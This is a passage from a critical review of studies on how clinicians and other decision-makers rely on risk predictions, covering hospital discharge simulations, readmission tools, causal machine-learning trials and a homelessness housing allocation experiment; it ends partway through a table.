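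A default normally takes effect if the decision-maker does nothing. Here even participants who agreed had to click a button, so the experiment tested the effect of making disagreement take more work rather than the effect of inertia. Cox and colleagues had in mind a hospital system that would prepare the discharge orders automatically unless a doctor objected.

| | Records only | Recommendation shown | Recommendation as default |
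|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43 | 42 | 40 |
| Average stay, in days | 7.77 | 7.16 | 6.68 |
| Earnings per simulated day | $2.83 | $3.15 | $3.62 |
| Readmissions, all patients | 10.2% | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| Readmissions, high-risk patients | 13.5% | 12.7% | 10.8% |

Only the default group differed reliably from the group with records alone. After adjustment for differences among patients and among participants, its patients' stays were 0.88 days shorter (p = 0.012). Stays were 0.44 days shorter in the group shown the recommendation without the default, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.152). The default group also earned significantly more per day than the group with records alone (p = 0.0002). The group shown the recommendation without the default earned more too (p = 0.033), but that difference is not significant after correction for three comparisons.

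Cox and colleagues conclude that the tool works better as a default than as plain information. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference in earnings between those two groups (p = 0.046) is not significant after the correction either. The experiment shows that the tool with the default works better than records alone, but not how much of the improvement came from the default.

Earnings add little independent evidence, because participants who discharge patients sooner collect the same payments in fewer days. Without a day limit, participants made their 30 discharges in an average of 54 simulated days with records alone, 47 days with the recommendation and 42 days with the default.

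The evidence on high-risk patients is weaker than the evidence on length of stay. The raw gap in readmissions between the default and records-only groups is 2.7 percentage points. If the 1,063 high-risk discharges were spread about evenly across the three groups, the margin of error is nearly 5 points either way. The paper's regression puts the reduction at 4.5 points (p = 0.027), but it controls for whether the participant discharged the patient before or after the recommended day, which the default influences. The researchers could have removed much of the noise by comparing the model's risk estimates on the days of discharge instead of the readmissions that the computer drew at random.

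The default group also discharged patients earlier when the tool had no recommendation. Among patients discharged on "Physician Judgment" days, the default group's stays were 0.47 days shorter than stays with records alone (p = 0.003), while the recommendation without the default made almost no difference. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that having to justify disagreement made participants study the tool's charts more closely. But the justification form alone could have produced the same pattern. Participants had to fill it in to discharge a patient against a "Do Not Discharge" recommendation, but not once the output changed to "Physician Judgment". If they waited for that change to avoid the form, more early discharges would fall on those days.

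It is also unclear whether finding the tool useful improved participants' decisions. The 40 participants who gave its probabilities and intervals at least a middling rating for usefulness kept patients about half a day less than the other 42 who had the tool. But participants with high grades were more likely to be in the first group, and they may have been better at the task anyway. A similar problem arises in real hospitals. *Association of decision support for hospital discharge disposition with outcomes* examined a tool that advises where patients should go after discharge. Following its advice was associated with fewer readmissions, but having the tool made no significant difference to the readmission rate.

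Most participants were students, and the few doctors behaved differently. Residents kept patients almost a day longer than students did, without significantly fewer readmissions.

### Working against a day limit

To imitate a crowded hospital, the researchers gave 54 of the participants at most 45 simulated days. At three patients a day, this allowed 135 reviews, or an average of four and a half for each of the 30 patients. Readmissions were 11.9% of discharges with the limit and 7.8% without it (p = 0.0001). Residents were only in the group without the limit, but leaving them out barely changes the comparison.

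Cox and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the decisions worse. The time limit had no significant effect on length of stay, so participants did not simply send everyone home sooner. They may have released some patients too early and kept others longer than necessary, which would leave the average stay about the same.

### Patients who want to leave and patients who don't

Nobody in that experiment met a patient, so the charts contained everything that could matter. On a ward, a doctor also sees whether the patient looks ill and hears whether she feels ready to go home. The model leaves this out, which may bias its estimates. Its data came from patients whom doctors had already judged fit to leave, partly from what they saw at the bedside. If those patients did well, the model may underestimate the risk for someone with the same test results who looks much worse.

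Cox, Leeds and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of patients’ hospital discharge preferences on uptake of clinical decision support*, had 38 third- and fourth-year medical students examine actors, each playing one of eight surgical patients from the earlier experiment. All the patients had undergone operations with a readmission risk above 10%. Every student met four patients who were eager to go home and four who were reluctant. In other sessions the actors swapped scripts, while the records stayed the same. Students read each patient's record on a laptop outside the room, examined the patient, and then decided whether to discharge them. Half the students had the decision-support tool. Students earned $15 for each discharged patient who did not return.

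*Fit as a Fiddle or Sick as a Dog* (Cox, Leeds and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reprints the instructions, which allowed students 3 minutes 45 seconds per patient on the first simulated day and a minute less on later days. Under these instructions, students could use the decision support "or not as you see fit". But an undated version with the same title (Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues) specifies that the tool came in its default form and that students had to give reasons for overruling it.

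The scripts covered much more than whether patients wanted to go home. One patient, "Ashley Barnes", is a 28-year-old recovering from colon surgery. In the eager version, she walks the hallway without trouble, has a good appetite and plenty of help at home. In the reluctant version, she struggles to get out of bed, feels sick when she eats and has nobody to collect her until much later in the day. A doctor who keeps the reluctant Ashley in hospital is responding to her symptoms and social circumstances as well as her preference. The scripts also sometimes contradicted the patient's record. On days four to six, Ashley is recorded as taking nothing by mouth, but in the eager script she is tolerating food well.

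Students with the tool kept patients for an average of 8.06 days, compared with 8.83 days for students without it (p = 0.015). The script had a larger effect, with students keeping reluctant patients about 2.1 days longer than eager ones. By chance, women made up 63% of the students without the tool and 26% of those with it, and women had kept patients longer in the earlier experiment. Adjusting for gender and other characteristics increased the tool's estimated effect from 0.96 to 1.16 days, so this imbalance does not explain the result.

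Readmissions were too rare to show whether the tool made discharges safer. Average earnings of $112.11 with the tool and $110.53 without it imply 10 and 12 readmissions respectively, out of 152 discharges in each group.

### How much agreement the tool produced

Students with the tool discharged the patient on 48% of the days when it recommended "Discharge". Students without the tool never saw this advice, but they discharged on 38% of the same kind of days. They were reading the same records as the model and could see the same recovery. The tool's influence should therefore be measured by the difference between the two rates, 10 percentage points, which is uncertain (p = 0.083).

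| Patient | Agreement without the tool | Agreement with the tool | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant actor | 25% | 38% | 12 points | 0.019 |
| Eager actor | 51% | 58% | 7 points | 0.410 |
| All actors | 38% | 48% | 10 points | 0.083 |
| Charts only, same eight patients | 33% | 60% | 27 points | below 0.001 |

The percentages are shares of days rather than of patients, and every patient was eventually discharged. A student who keeps a patient for two days against the advice and discharges the patient on the third has followed the advice on one day in three. If the chance of discharge were the same every day, 48% would mean that patients left, on average, on about the second day of "Discharge" advice, and 25% on about the fourth.

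The published abstract emphasises that uptake was 20 points higher for eager than for reluctant patients, 58% against 38%. But students sent eager patients home sooner with or without the tool, and the gap was 26 points among students who had no advice to follow. The 20-point gap therefore does not show selective adherence, in which people follow advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. The tool changed decisions about reluctant patients slightly more, by 12 points against 7 for eager patients, although these estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ.

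Meeting the patient seems to have weakened the tool's influence considerably. In the undated version by Cox and colleagues, agreement rose by 27 points when participants saw only charts. For the same eight patients, it rose by 10 points when participants also examined an actor. These figures come from two experiments with different participants, payments and time limits, so the comparison is only suggestive. Stays were also more than a day longer with the actors, whether or not students had the tool.

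The actor experiment provides almost no evidence about how a "Do Not Discharge" recommendation affects decisions. The tool gave that recommendation for only one patient, on the first day, and 37 of the 38 students kept that patient in hospital, including all those without the tool.

### Neither ignored nor over-relied on?

Cox and colleagues conclude that the students neither ignored the tool nor relied on it too much. It is plausible that they didn't ignore it, because the tool shortened stays in both experiments, whether students had a patient in front of them or only a chart. The increase in agreement is weaker evidence, and some of the effect may come from students wanting to avoid the form.

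Students with the tool still responded to patients' reluctance to leave. Their odds of discharging a reluctant patient were 67% lower than those of participants who had seen only the charts, while the odds for students without the tool were 40% lower. Patients' eagerness to leave raised the odds of discharge by 75% among students without the tool but had no significant effect among those with it. Cox and colleagues interpret this as protection against sending eager patients home too early.

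These estimates depend heavily on how the researchers classified the days of each stay. In the 2020 version, Cox and colleagues estimated the reductions for reluctant patients at 58% and 51%, which are much closer together. They also found no significant overall effect of eagerness in either group. In the undated version, patients' reports mattered only when they agreed with the clinical record.

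A larger problem is that the simulation gave students no good reason to listen to the actors playing the patients. As in the chart experiment, the computer decided each readmission at random, using the model's estimated probability for the day of discharge. An eager Ashley and a reluctant Ashley who left on the same day had the same chance of returning, but the instructions did not tell students this. Students who kept a patient longer because of nausea or worry about being alone were therefore responding to information that was irrelevant in the simulation, though doing so might have been good medicine on a real ward.

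The experiment did not test for over-reliance, because no patient had symptoms that showed the tool was wrong. Students could not have done better by combining its estimates with what they learned in the examination room, so their responses to the actors do not show that they weighed the two correctly. The responses show only that the tool did not stop students from paying attention to patients.

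Students could understand and believe the tool's estimates and still have a financial reason to reject "Discharge" advice, so it is equally hard to call their frequent rejections under-reliance. They lost $15 if a patient returned but paid nothing for an extra day in hospital. If a patient's risk of returning was 12% today and would be 10% tomorrow, waiting raised the student's expected payment from $13.20 to $13.50. The tool was designed to recommend discharge as soon as the risk was safely below the target, to free the bed.

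The same circularity limits the chart experiment, because the tool's model generated the readmissions. Among low- and medium-risk patients, discharge before the recommended day significantly increased readmissions, while discharge after it did not significantly reduce them. These results therefore do not independently support the tool's timing. Cox and colleagues say that they were testing whether people would use the tool's information, and that only a trial on hospital wards could also show whether the model is a sound basis for decisions.

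A simulation could still test over-reliance if some of the actors' symptoms were real risk factors for readmission that the tool left out. Researchers could then see whether students overruled the tool for those patients and followed it for the rest.

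## Readmission and risk scores in working hospitals

The Emory simulations used computer-generated readmissions. In a real hospital, a readmission score can help a patient only if someone sees it, then provides care the patient would not otherwise have had, and that care works. Few researchers have followed a tool through all these steps. In *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, Fakha and Boonstra (2026) looked for studies of AI tools used when patients move between care settings and found only 21 published since 2013.

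### A purple dot on the whiteboard

*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot of a readmission risk tool at a 142-bed regional hospital in La Crosse, Wisconsin, part of the Mayo Clinic's health system. The pilot ran from November 2018 to April 2019. The software company Jvion had trained the model on data from its other clients and adjusted it with two years of records from La Crosse. The model combined medical records with social and demographic data, some of it matched to patients only by postal code.

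Each morning, before the working day began, the tool produced a report on every patient it classed as high-risk. The report listed the factors behind the risk and proposed actions from a set of 26. These included referrals to a dietician or a physical therapist, a plan for monitoring weight or pain, closer coordination with the patient's own doctor, and extra teaching before discharge.

The reports were on a separate website because the hospital had no spare IT staff to build them into the patient records. A busy nurse could easily have gone all day without opening the site, so the project team worked the tool into existing routines. Staff put a purple dot next to each high-risk patient's name on the ward whiteboard. At a short daily team meeting, they discussed the proposed actions and decided how to carry them out. Discharge planners also contacted physicians every day about the recommendations,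 and the team used the tool again in a meeting with outpatient care coordinators.

To avoid overloading staff, the hospital set the tool to flag roughly the riskiest fifth of patients. During the pilot it flagged 611 of 2,460 hospitalizations, or about a quarter. Romero-Brufau and colleagues measured its accuracy on patients from before staff began acting on the flags. The tool flagged 65% of the stays that were followed by a readmission (its sensitivity) and left unflagged 89% of the stays that were not (its specificity). Because most patients don't return, even a specificity of 89% produces many false alarms, and only 43% of the flagged patients came back.

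### Using the flag but doubting the advice

Staff told the project team that many of the proposed actions were inappropriate, not useful or poorly tailored to the patient. Very different patients often got the same recommendations, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues concede that for most patients the list was essentially a standard checklist. They think the most useful part of the tool was the flag, which showed staff which patients to discuss first.

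Staff can therefore rely on a tool's prediction without relying on the action it proposes. A nurse may accept that a patient is likely to be readmitted but see no point in a dietician's appointment, perhaps because she knows the patient can't afford the food the dietician would suggest. A single rate of agreement with the tool would hide this difference. The La Crosse paper doesn't report such a rate, or how often staff carried out each action, and its account of staff opinion is anecdotal. Their low opinion of the actions also doesn't show that the actions were wrong, since even a dull standard checklist can catch things that people forget.

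The same team did survey staff about a different tool, which identified diabetes patients at risk of poor blood sugar control in three outpatient clinics. *A lesson in implementation* (Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues, 2020) reports 45 responses from before the tool was introduced and 38 from after. Favourable answers about how well staff coordinated care rose from 11 to 21, and unfavourable ones fell from 14 to 3. Yet only 14% of users would have recommended the tool. They most often liked that it got the team talking about patients' needs, and they were least happy with the actions it proposed. The surveys were small, anonymous and voluntary, but the complaint about proposed actions is the same as in La Crosse.

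### How much of the fall came from the tool

| 30-day readmission rate | Same months a year earlier | Pilot period |
|---|---|---|
| La Crosse, all patients | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| Three comparison hospitals | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| La Crosse, high-risk patients | 43% | 34% |
| La Crosse, low-risk patients | 5.0% | 6.1% |

The readmission rate in La Crosse fell by 3.3 percentage points. At the comparison hospitals, which belong to the same health system but did not use the tool, it fell by 0.5 points. The difference is 2.8 points, or a quarter of La Crosse's original rate.

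La Crosse's readmission rate started well above that of the comparison hospitals and ended slightly below it. If the earlier winter was unusually bad, the rate would probably have fallen even without the tool. Because the pilot included only one hospital, the tool's effect also cannot be separated from that of anything else that changed there that year. Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge that other improvement projects may have contributed. Their significance test (p < 0.001) treats the comparison hospitals' half-point fall as exact, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

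The rates for the two risk groups are also hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 8.1%. If 34% of the 611 flagged patients and 6.1% of the other 1,849 returned, there were about 321 readmissions, or 13% of hospitalizations, which would be an increase on the year before. The overall rate may cover a wider set of admissions than the tool assessed, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

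Romero-Brufau and colleagues calculate that the programme prevented one readmission for every 11 high-risk patients. This assumes that the tool caused the whole fall in their readmission rate, from 43% to 34%. But the high-risk group may have changed between the two years. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that the tool would have flagged about 17% of patients in the earlier period, compared with 25% in the pilot. Flagging more patients will include some who are less likely to return, which lowers the group's readmission rate even if nobody does anything for them.

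The results are encouraging enough to justify a randomised trial, but they are weak evidence that the tool prevented readmissions. They are even weaker evidence about reliance, because the flag, the proposed actions and the new team discussions started at the same time.

### Predicted risk and predicted benefit

La Crosse concentrated on the patients most likely to return. This makes sense if extra care lowers everybody's risk by the same proportion. Follow-up that prevents a tenth of readmissions avoids 6 per 100 patients whose risk is 60%, but only 2 per 100 patients whose risk is 20%. Some patients, however, are at high risk because of advanced illness that a phone call can't change, while others are at moderate risk for a reason that a nurse could put right in ten minutes. What matters for sharing out follow-up is the predicted benefit:

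predicted benefit = risk without follow-up − risk with follow-up

Three invented groups of patients show how this can differ from predicted risk.

| Patients | Risk without follow-up | Risk with follow-up | Readmissions avoided per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced heart and kidney disease, already under close care | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| Several new drugs that nobody has explained | 20% | 12% | 8 |
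| Minor operation, otherwise healthy | 4% | 4% | 0 |

A hospital with 100 follow-up places would prevent four times as many readmissions by giving the places to the second group as by giving them to the first. But a perfectly accurate risk score would rank the first group highest, because its patients are more likely to return. A clinician who followed the score would therefore send nurses to patients they could do little to help.

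The benefit of follow-up care is much harder to predict than the risk of readmission. A hospital can check a risk score by waiting 30 days to see who comes back. Checking a benefit score for a single patient would require knowing what happens to that patient both with and without follow-up, and the hospital sees only one of those outcomes. Researchers have to estimate the benefit by comparing similar patients who did and didn't receive follow-up.

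*A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) used causal forests, a method that uses many decision trees to find groups of patients who respond differently to the same treatment. The data came from Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer that runs its own hospitals. Marafino, Schuler and their colleagues estimated that Kaiser's existing follow-up programme for high-risk patients prevented 1,246 readmissions a year, or one for every 33 patients treated. Choosing patients by predicted benefit instead could prevent as many as 4,458, or one for every 23.

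Much of that increase would come from treating more people. The figures imply about 41,000 patients a year under the existing programme and about 103,000 under the alternative. If the programme stayed the same size and prevented one readmission for every 23 patients, the number of readmissions prevented would rise to about 1,800 a year.

### The Kaiser Permanente trial

Kaiser then tried a benefit score. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Marafino, Plimier and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised evaluation at 19 hospitals in Northern California. The follow-up programme included a medication check, help booking a primary care appointment, and weekly phone calls for 30 days. Until then, Kaiser had routinely offered it only to patients whose estimated risk of returning to hospital or dying within 30 days was above 25%.

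For patients below that line, the researchers fitted one regression model to patients from before the programme began and another to patients from after. A new patient's expected benefit is the difference between the two models' predictions. Because earlier follow-up had gone mainly to high-risk patients, the data must have contained little direct evidence about how lower-risk patients respond to it.

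Between May and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 9,959 lower-risk patients with a high predicted benefit to the programme or to usual care. Within 30 days, 7.7% of the programme group and 8.2% of the usual-care group had an unplanned readmission. The ratio of the two rates is 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.07, so the result is compatible with anything from 18% fewer readmissions to 7% more. If the half-point difference is real, the programme prevented one readmission for about every 200 patients referred to it. The earlier estimate was one for every 23, although it covered a different mix of patients.

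Staff did not always follow the assignment, as case managers could close a patient's referral or enrol somebody from the usual-care group. They mostly closed referrals because the patient was already getting similar help, such as home nursing, or had a need that the programme didn't suit, such as active alcohol misuse. Marafino and colleagues suggest this may partly reflect a mild form of algorithm aversion, but the recorded reasons look more like sensible use of private information, since a weekly call adds little for a patient a nurse already visits. The overrides made the two groups' care more alike, which made the trial less able to detect an effect.

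Marafino and colleagues put more weight on a comparison over time. They divided the number of readmissions by the number a risk model predicted. This ratio was 0.97 before the trial, 0.79 during it and 0.81 in the following six months, when Kaiser offered the programme to every eligible patient. They take the fall as a sign that choosing patients by benefit may have lasting effects. But the programme can account for only a small part of the fall. If follow-up cuts readmissions by 6% and half the patients are assigned to it, the ratio should fall from 0.97 to about 0.94. It should then have fallen further when Kaiser offered the programme to every eligible patient, but it didn't, so something else probably changed in 2022.

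Data from before the trial show why random assignment matters. From 2021, case managers had picked some lower-risk patients for the programme themselves. Of the patients referred before the trial, 12.5% returned or died within 30 days, compared with 9.9% of those not referred. The case managers had probably noticed who was sicker and referred them, which would make the programme look harmful even if it did no harm.

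The trial does not show whether hospitals should rank patients by benefit or by risk, because everyone in it had a high predicted benefit. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, a 2026 study of people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, compared the two rankings. Ranking by benefit led to fewer acute care visits, although staff reached and enrolled similar shares of patients in both groups. It tended to pick people at a turning point, such as a new diagnosis, a new drug or an insurer's refusal to pay, while ranking by risk picked people with several chronic illnesses who were often in hospital already. The cohort study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

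### One changed plan in 644

Kaiser's score determined whom the hospital would contact, whereas the score that researchers tested at the university hospital in Maastricht, the Netherlands, did not lead to any particular action. The trial, called MARS-ED, used the RISKINDEX, which estimates an emergency patient's risk of dying within 31 days from age, sex and at least four routine laboratory tests.

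van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*, set out the procedure. The physician first assessed the patient fully. A researcher then asked how ill the patient seemed, how concerned the physician was, and whether the patient's death within 31 days would come as a surprise. For half the patients, chosen at random, the researcher next showed the physician the score, along with the average risk for people of the same age and sex. The physician said whether the score was higher or lower than expected, and whether to change the treatment plan because of it. Possible changes included ordering more tests, admitting or discharging the patient, and calling in intensive care.

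The score predicted deaths well. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the physicians' answers to the three questions. But it changed the plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose physicians saw it, and the true rate of such changes is very unlikely to be above 1%. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

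The score was higher than the physicians expected for 27% of patients and lower for 25%, about 330 patients in all. The physicians may well have changed their minds about many of those patients' risk. But the trial didn't collect a second estimate of risk, so its results can't be used to calculate the weight of advice or to distinguish complete acceptance of the score from complete disregard for it.

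The trial also can't show whether the physicians should have changed more plans. A physician who has already admitted a patient with pneumonia and started antibiotics may have no treatment to add after learning that the risk of death is 15% rather than 8%. To establish under-reliance, researchers would have to identify patients for whom a different plan would have been better. The physicians saw the score only after they had made a plan. Showing it earlier might have had more effect, but the researchers would then have lost the physicians' independent judgments.

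An earlier trial at Yale's hospitals, REVEAL-HF, showed clinicians the score at a more useful moment and still found no effect. Ahmad, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*, randomly assigned 3,124 patients to usual care or to an alert that gave clinicians the patient's risk of dying within a year. The alert appeared while clinicians were entering orders, and the risk score had an AUC of 0.74. In the alert group, 38.9% of patients were readmitted within 30 days or died within a year, compared with 39.3% under usual care. The groups also did not differ significantly in prescriptions of heart failure drugs, implanted defibrillators or referrals to palliative care.

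Tariq Ahmad, who led the trial, acknowledged at an American Heart Association meeting that many clinicians may pay little or no attention to such alerts, The Hospitalist reported. Of those who did respond, 64% were "not sure" whether they agreed with the estimate and 29% thought it seemed appropriate, according to the news service 2 Minute Medicine.

Sometimes even an accurate risk score has almost no room to improve a decision, because clinicians would have done the same thing without it. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, a 2025 experiment with written cases, physicians recommended a conversation about future care in 98% of cases with a poor prognosis before they saw any prediction. Seeing a prediction changed 1.3% of their recommendations across all cases.

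### What a score has to change

Reliance affects patients only when following the score leads to different care. For a readmission flag, the effect is

readmissions avoided = flagged patients × share whose care changes × average fall in their risk

Suppose a tool flags 600 patients, staff change the care of half of them, and the change lowers those patients' risk by 5 percentage points. The tool then prevents 15 readmissions. If staff change the care of only one patient, as in Maastricht, it can prevent at most one. A higher AUC prevents more readmissions only if it leads staff to change the care of more patients or to choose patients whom the treatment helps more.

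Scores have had more effect when they led directly to a particular action. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a hospital alert that automatically called the rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse, without a ward nurse first having to decide whether to believe the score. Fewer inpatients died after the alert was introduced, although the study can't prove that the alert was the reason. The team also had more calls to answer. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 review, identifies only a few tools that improved care as well as predicting an outcome. One flags patients who need an ECG, a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity, within two hours of triage. With this tool, staff missed fewer ECGs and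 found more treatable heart rhythm problems within 48 hours.

Advice can also work when it arrives before people have made up their minds. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI) led to improved* (Xi, 2026) describes a study in which triage nurses received AI advice while deciding how urgent each case was. They became better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

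*Barriers and Enablers for Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Tool* (Nair, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 staff in a Swedish health service who might have to use a planned readmission risk tool for heart failure patients. The staff wanted the reasons for each risk estimate and a checklist of next steps based on clinical guidelines. La Crosse's staff were given reasons and proposed actions but found many of the actions too generic, so a checklist alone may not be enough.

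The Swedish staff also worried that the tool might flag too many patients and add to their work. If a heart clinic has ten urgent appointments a week and the tool flags thirty people, staff who accept every flag still have to decide which twenty will wait.

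## Choosing which homeless households get scarce housing

Agencies that house homeless people often disagree about whom to help first, whereas a heart clinic choosing ten patients out of thirty knows what it wants to prevent. A prediction cannot settle that disagreement. In the St. Louis system, families who call a homelessness hotline may get short-term emergency shelter or transitional housing, which lasts longer and includes a case manager and sometimes treatment for health problems. Transitional housing costs more, so there is less of it, and when two households need the same open place, one of them goes to the shelter instead.

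### Need against benefit

Two invented households show why the choice is hard.

| Invented household | Chance of returning to homelessness after shelter | Chance after transitional housing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: parent with a serious mental illness and no income | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| B: parent who has just lost a job | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

Household A would get the place under a rule that puts need first, because it would do worse in the shelter, while household B would get it under a rule that puts benefit first, because its chances would improve more. Across 100 such pairs, the benefit rule would lead to 100 returns to homelessness and the need rule to 110.

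Defenders of the need rule can accept those ten extra returns. They argue that the worst-off household has the strongest claim to help, and that a system that always picks those who respond best will keep passing over people with severe illnesses because they are hard to help. Opponents reply that the place does less good with household A, and that household B's return to homelessness is also a serious harm. Hospital follow-up raised a similar choice between risk and predicted benefit, but both of those rankings were ways of preventing readmissions, whereas in housing, helping the neediest may be a goal in its own right.

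A third rule, easily confused with the benefit rule, gives the place to the household least likely to return once housed. If household C has a 15% risk of returning after shelter and 10% after transitional housing, C gets the place ahead of both A and B under this rule, although transitional housing lowers its risk by only 5 percentage points. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) draws on the work of Jon Elster, who studied how institutions share out scarce goods, and treats greatest need, greatest improvement and best final result as separate principles.

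The philosopher John Broome favoured a lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) explains that he thought if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should not leave a person with no chance at all. If risk in the shelter measures the claim, household A gets the place with a probability of 80/130, or 62%. If the reduction in risk measures it, A's probability falls to 20/50, or 40%. The lottery makes the choice of measure less decisive, but someone still has to decide what counts as a claim.

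### An experiment with St. Louis records

*Just Resource Allocation?* (Kube, Das and colleagues, 2022) examines how predictions affect people who face this choice. The researchers recruited 458 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $3 each. The participants were overwhelmingly white and male, and they were not caseworkers. The predictions came from a statistical model trained on records of homeless households in St. Louis. For each household, the model estimated the chance of needing services again within two years if placed in shelter, and the chance if placed in transitional housing.

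Participants did three tasks in a fixed order:

1. They read short descriptions of households, covering matters such as family size, income and disability, and guessed whether each household's risk was low, medium or high. Half of them had first studied examples labelled with the model's predictions.
2. They saw ten pairs of households and chose one from each pair for transitional housing. Half saw only descriptions. The others also saw the predicted risk under each service, again as low, medium or high.
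3. They chose between 12 more pairs, this time with only the predictions and no descriptions. The researchers told a third of them to put need first and a third to put outcomes first, and gave the rest no goal.

In the last task, 94 of the 179 participants with no goal chose mainly by outcome and 67 mainly by vulnerability, meaning they scored at least 7 out of 10 for consistency with that rule. The other 18 fitted neither type. In simulations of people who chose at random, at most 52% reached that score for either rule, compared with 90% of the real participants.

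The study uses "outcome" inconsistently. The scoring rewarded choosing the household with the lower risk in transitional housing, which favours household C, but participants told to be efficient were told that efficiency meant the biggest benefit. Kube and colleagues explain that three risk levels were too coarse to separate the two rules cleanly. The experiment therefore can't establish whether outcome-oriented participants wanted to do the most good with the place or to give it to the household most likely to succeed.

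### Three types of decision-maker

What participants had seen in the earlier tasks made a large difference to their type in the last one.

| Predictions seen before the last task | Outcome-oriented | Vulnerability-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 23 |
| In the labelled examples only | 28 | 12 |
| In the second task only | 27 | 18 |
| In both | 27 | 14 |

Of the people who had seen no predictions before, 34% were outcome-oriented, compared with 65% of those who had. From this, Kube and colleagues infer three groups of roughly equal size. One prioritises vulnerability and another prioritises outcomes, regardless of the information they see. The third favours the vulnerable household until its members have some experience of outcome predictions, and then switches to prioritising outcomes.

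The study classified each person only once, so it did not observe anyone switching. The size of the third group is the difference between 65% and 34%. With only 35 people in the group without earlier predictions, that 31-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. It is also a net figure, so if predictions turned some people towards vulnerability, more than 31% must have turned towards outcomes. The evidence that earlier exposure to predictions shifts people's priorities is fairly strong (p = 0.0017), but the division into thirds is much less certain.

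In the second task, when people saw only descriptions of the households, those later classed as outcome-oriented picked the outcome household in 41% of pairs, and those later classed as vulnerability-oriented picked it in 44%. With predictions shown, the figures were 68% and 27%. Kube and colleagues conclude that the descriptions alone gave people too little information to act consistently on their own view of justice, and that the predictions let them do so.

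The order of the tasks may explain part of that gap. People in the prediction group who had just chosen by outcome in ten pairs labelled low, medium and high then saw 12 more pairs with the same labels, and probably kept choosing the same way. People who had seen only descriptions had no such habit to continue. The classification would therefore match earlier choices better in the prediction group even if predictions didn't clarify anyone's values.

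Kube and colleagues suggest that greater consistency could make the process fairer, since erratic decisions look arbitrary to the people they affect. But an agency can still be inconsistent even if each person in it decides consistently. Which type of participant decided a household's case hardly mattered when participants saw only descriptions, but it mattered a great deal once they saw predictions. The average obscures this difference. Across both types, the share of choices that went to the outcome household rose only from about 42% to 53%, because the two groups moved in opposite directions.

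The researchers chose the pairs in the second task so that the rules always disagreed. In random pairs from the St. Louis data, the rules disagreed only 1.5% of the time when risk was grouped into three levels. With exact probabilities, they disagreed in 33.5% of pairs and in 63.1% of choices among five households. (These figures probably compare need with benefit. If a household at high risk in the shelter also tends to be at high risk in transitional housing, need and lowest final risk should disagree in more than half of random pairs.) A caseworker with exact percentages and a long waiting list would often face this conflict.

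### When the prediction changes the aim

Appropriate reliance can only be measured against a right answer, and there may not be one here. A caseworker who picks household A, then switches to B after seeing the predictions, may have corrected a mistake or changed her mind about whom the agency should help.

A simple model separates the two. Suppose she scores each household by

priority = *w* × risk after shelter + (1 − *w*) × reduction in risk from housing

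where *w* is the importance she gives to need. With the figures in the table, she prefers household A whenever *w* is above 0.25. At *w* = 0.5, A scores 50 and B scores 40.

If the model then predicts that B's risk after shelter is 70%, when she had assumed 50%, B's score rises to 60 and she switches. Researchers can check whether her new estimate is more accurate, at least for groups of similar households. Suppose instead that she already knew all the figures, and that seeing the reductions side by side leads her to lower *w* to 0.2. Household B then wins by 34 to 32, and she makes the same switch without learning anything about either household. No later outcome can show whether she was right to switch.

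An agency could define which decisions are correct by fixing *w* itself. Under US federal policy, homelessness services should prioritise households by risk, which is close to the need rule. But evaluations of those services often count how many households return within two years, which rewards something closer to the benefit rule. The caseworker who switches to household B has therefore made an error under the official policy, even if every prediction was accurate, but has improved the agency's results under the evaluation.

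The St. Louis experiment did not recommend a household to participants, so it did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance in the usual sense. It would have revealed more about why participants switched if they had stated their goal and estimated each household's risk before and after seeing the predictions. It also did not test whether caseworkers, who have met such families and know the rules, are as easily swayed as people recruited online. Kube and colleagues call for a replication with caseworkers.

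### Telling people what they value

A system could also try to change someone's aim directly by telling them what their aim is. Chan, Doyle and colleagues tried this in three online experiments about donor kidneys (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Participants chose between two patients aged 40, one of whom would live longer with the transplant while the other had more dependent children. They also read a statement, supposedly from an AI model, telling them which of these two factors they cared about. The researchers had assigned the statements at random.

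In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, read the statement and then made the same choices again. Their decisions hardly changed. Chan and colleagues suspected that people had settled on a rule before reading the statement, so in the next two experiments, with 322 and 369 people, participants read it before making any kidney choices. In the third experiment, the researchers also attributed some of the statements to "expert psychologists".

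| Statement about the participant | Longer-lived patient chosen, second experiment | Longer-lived patient chosen, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
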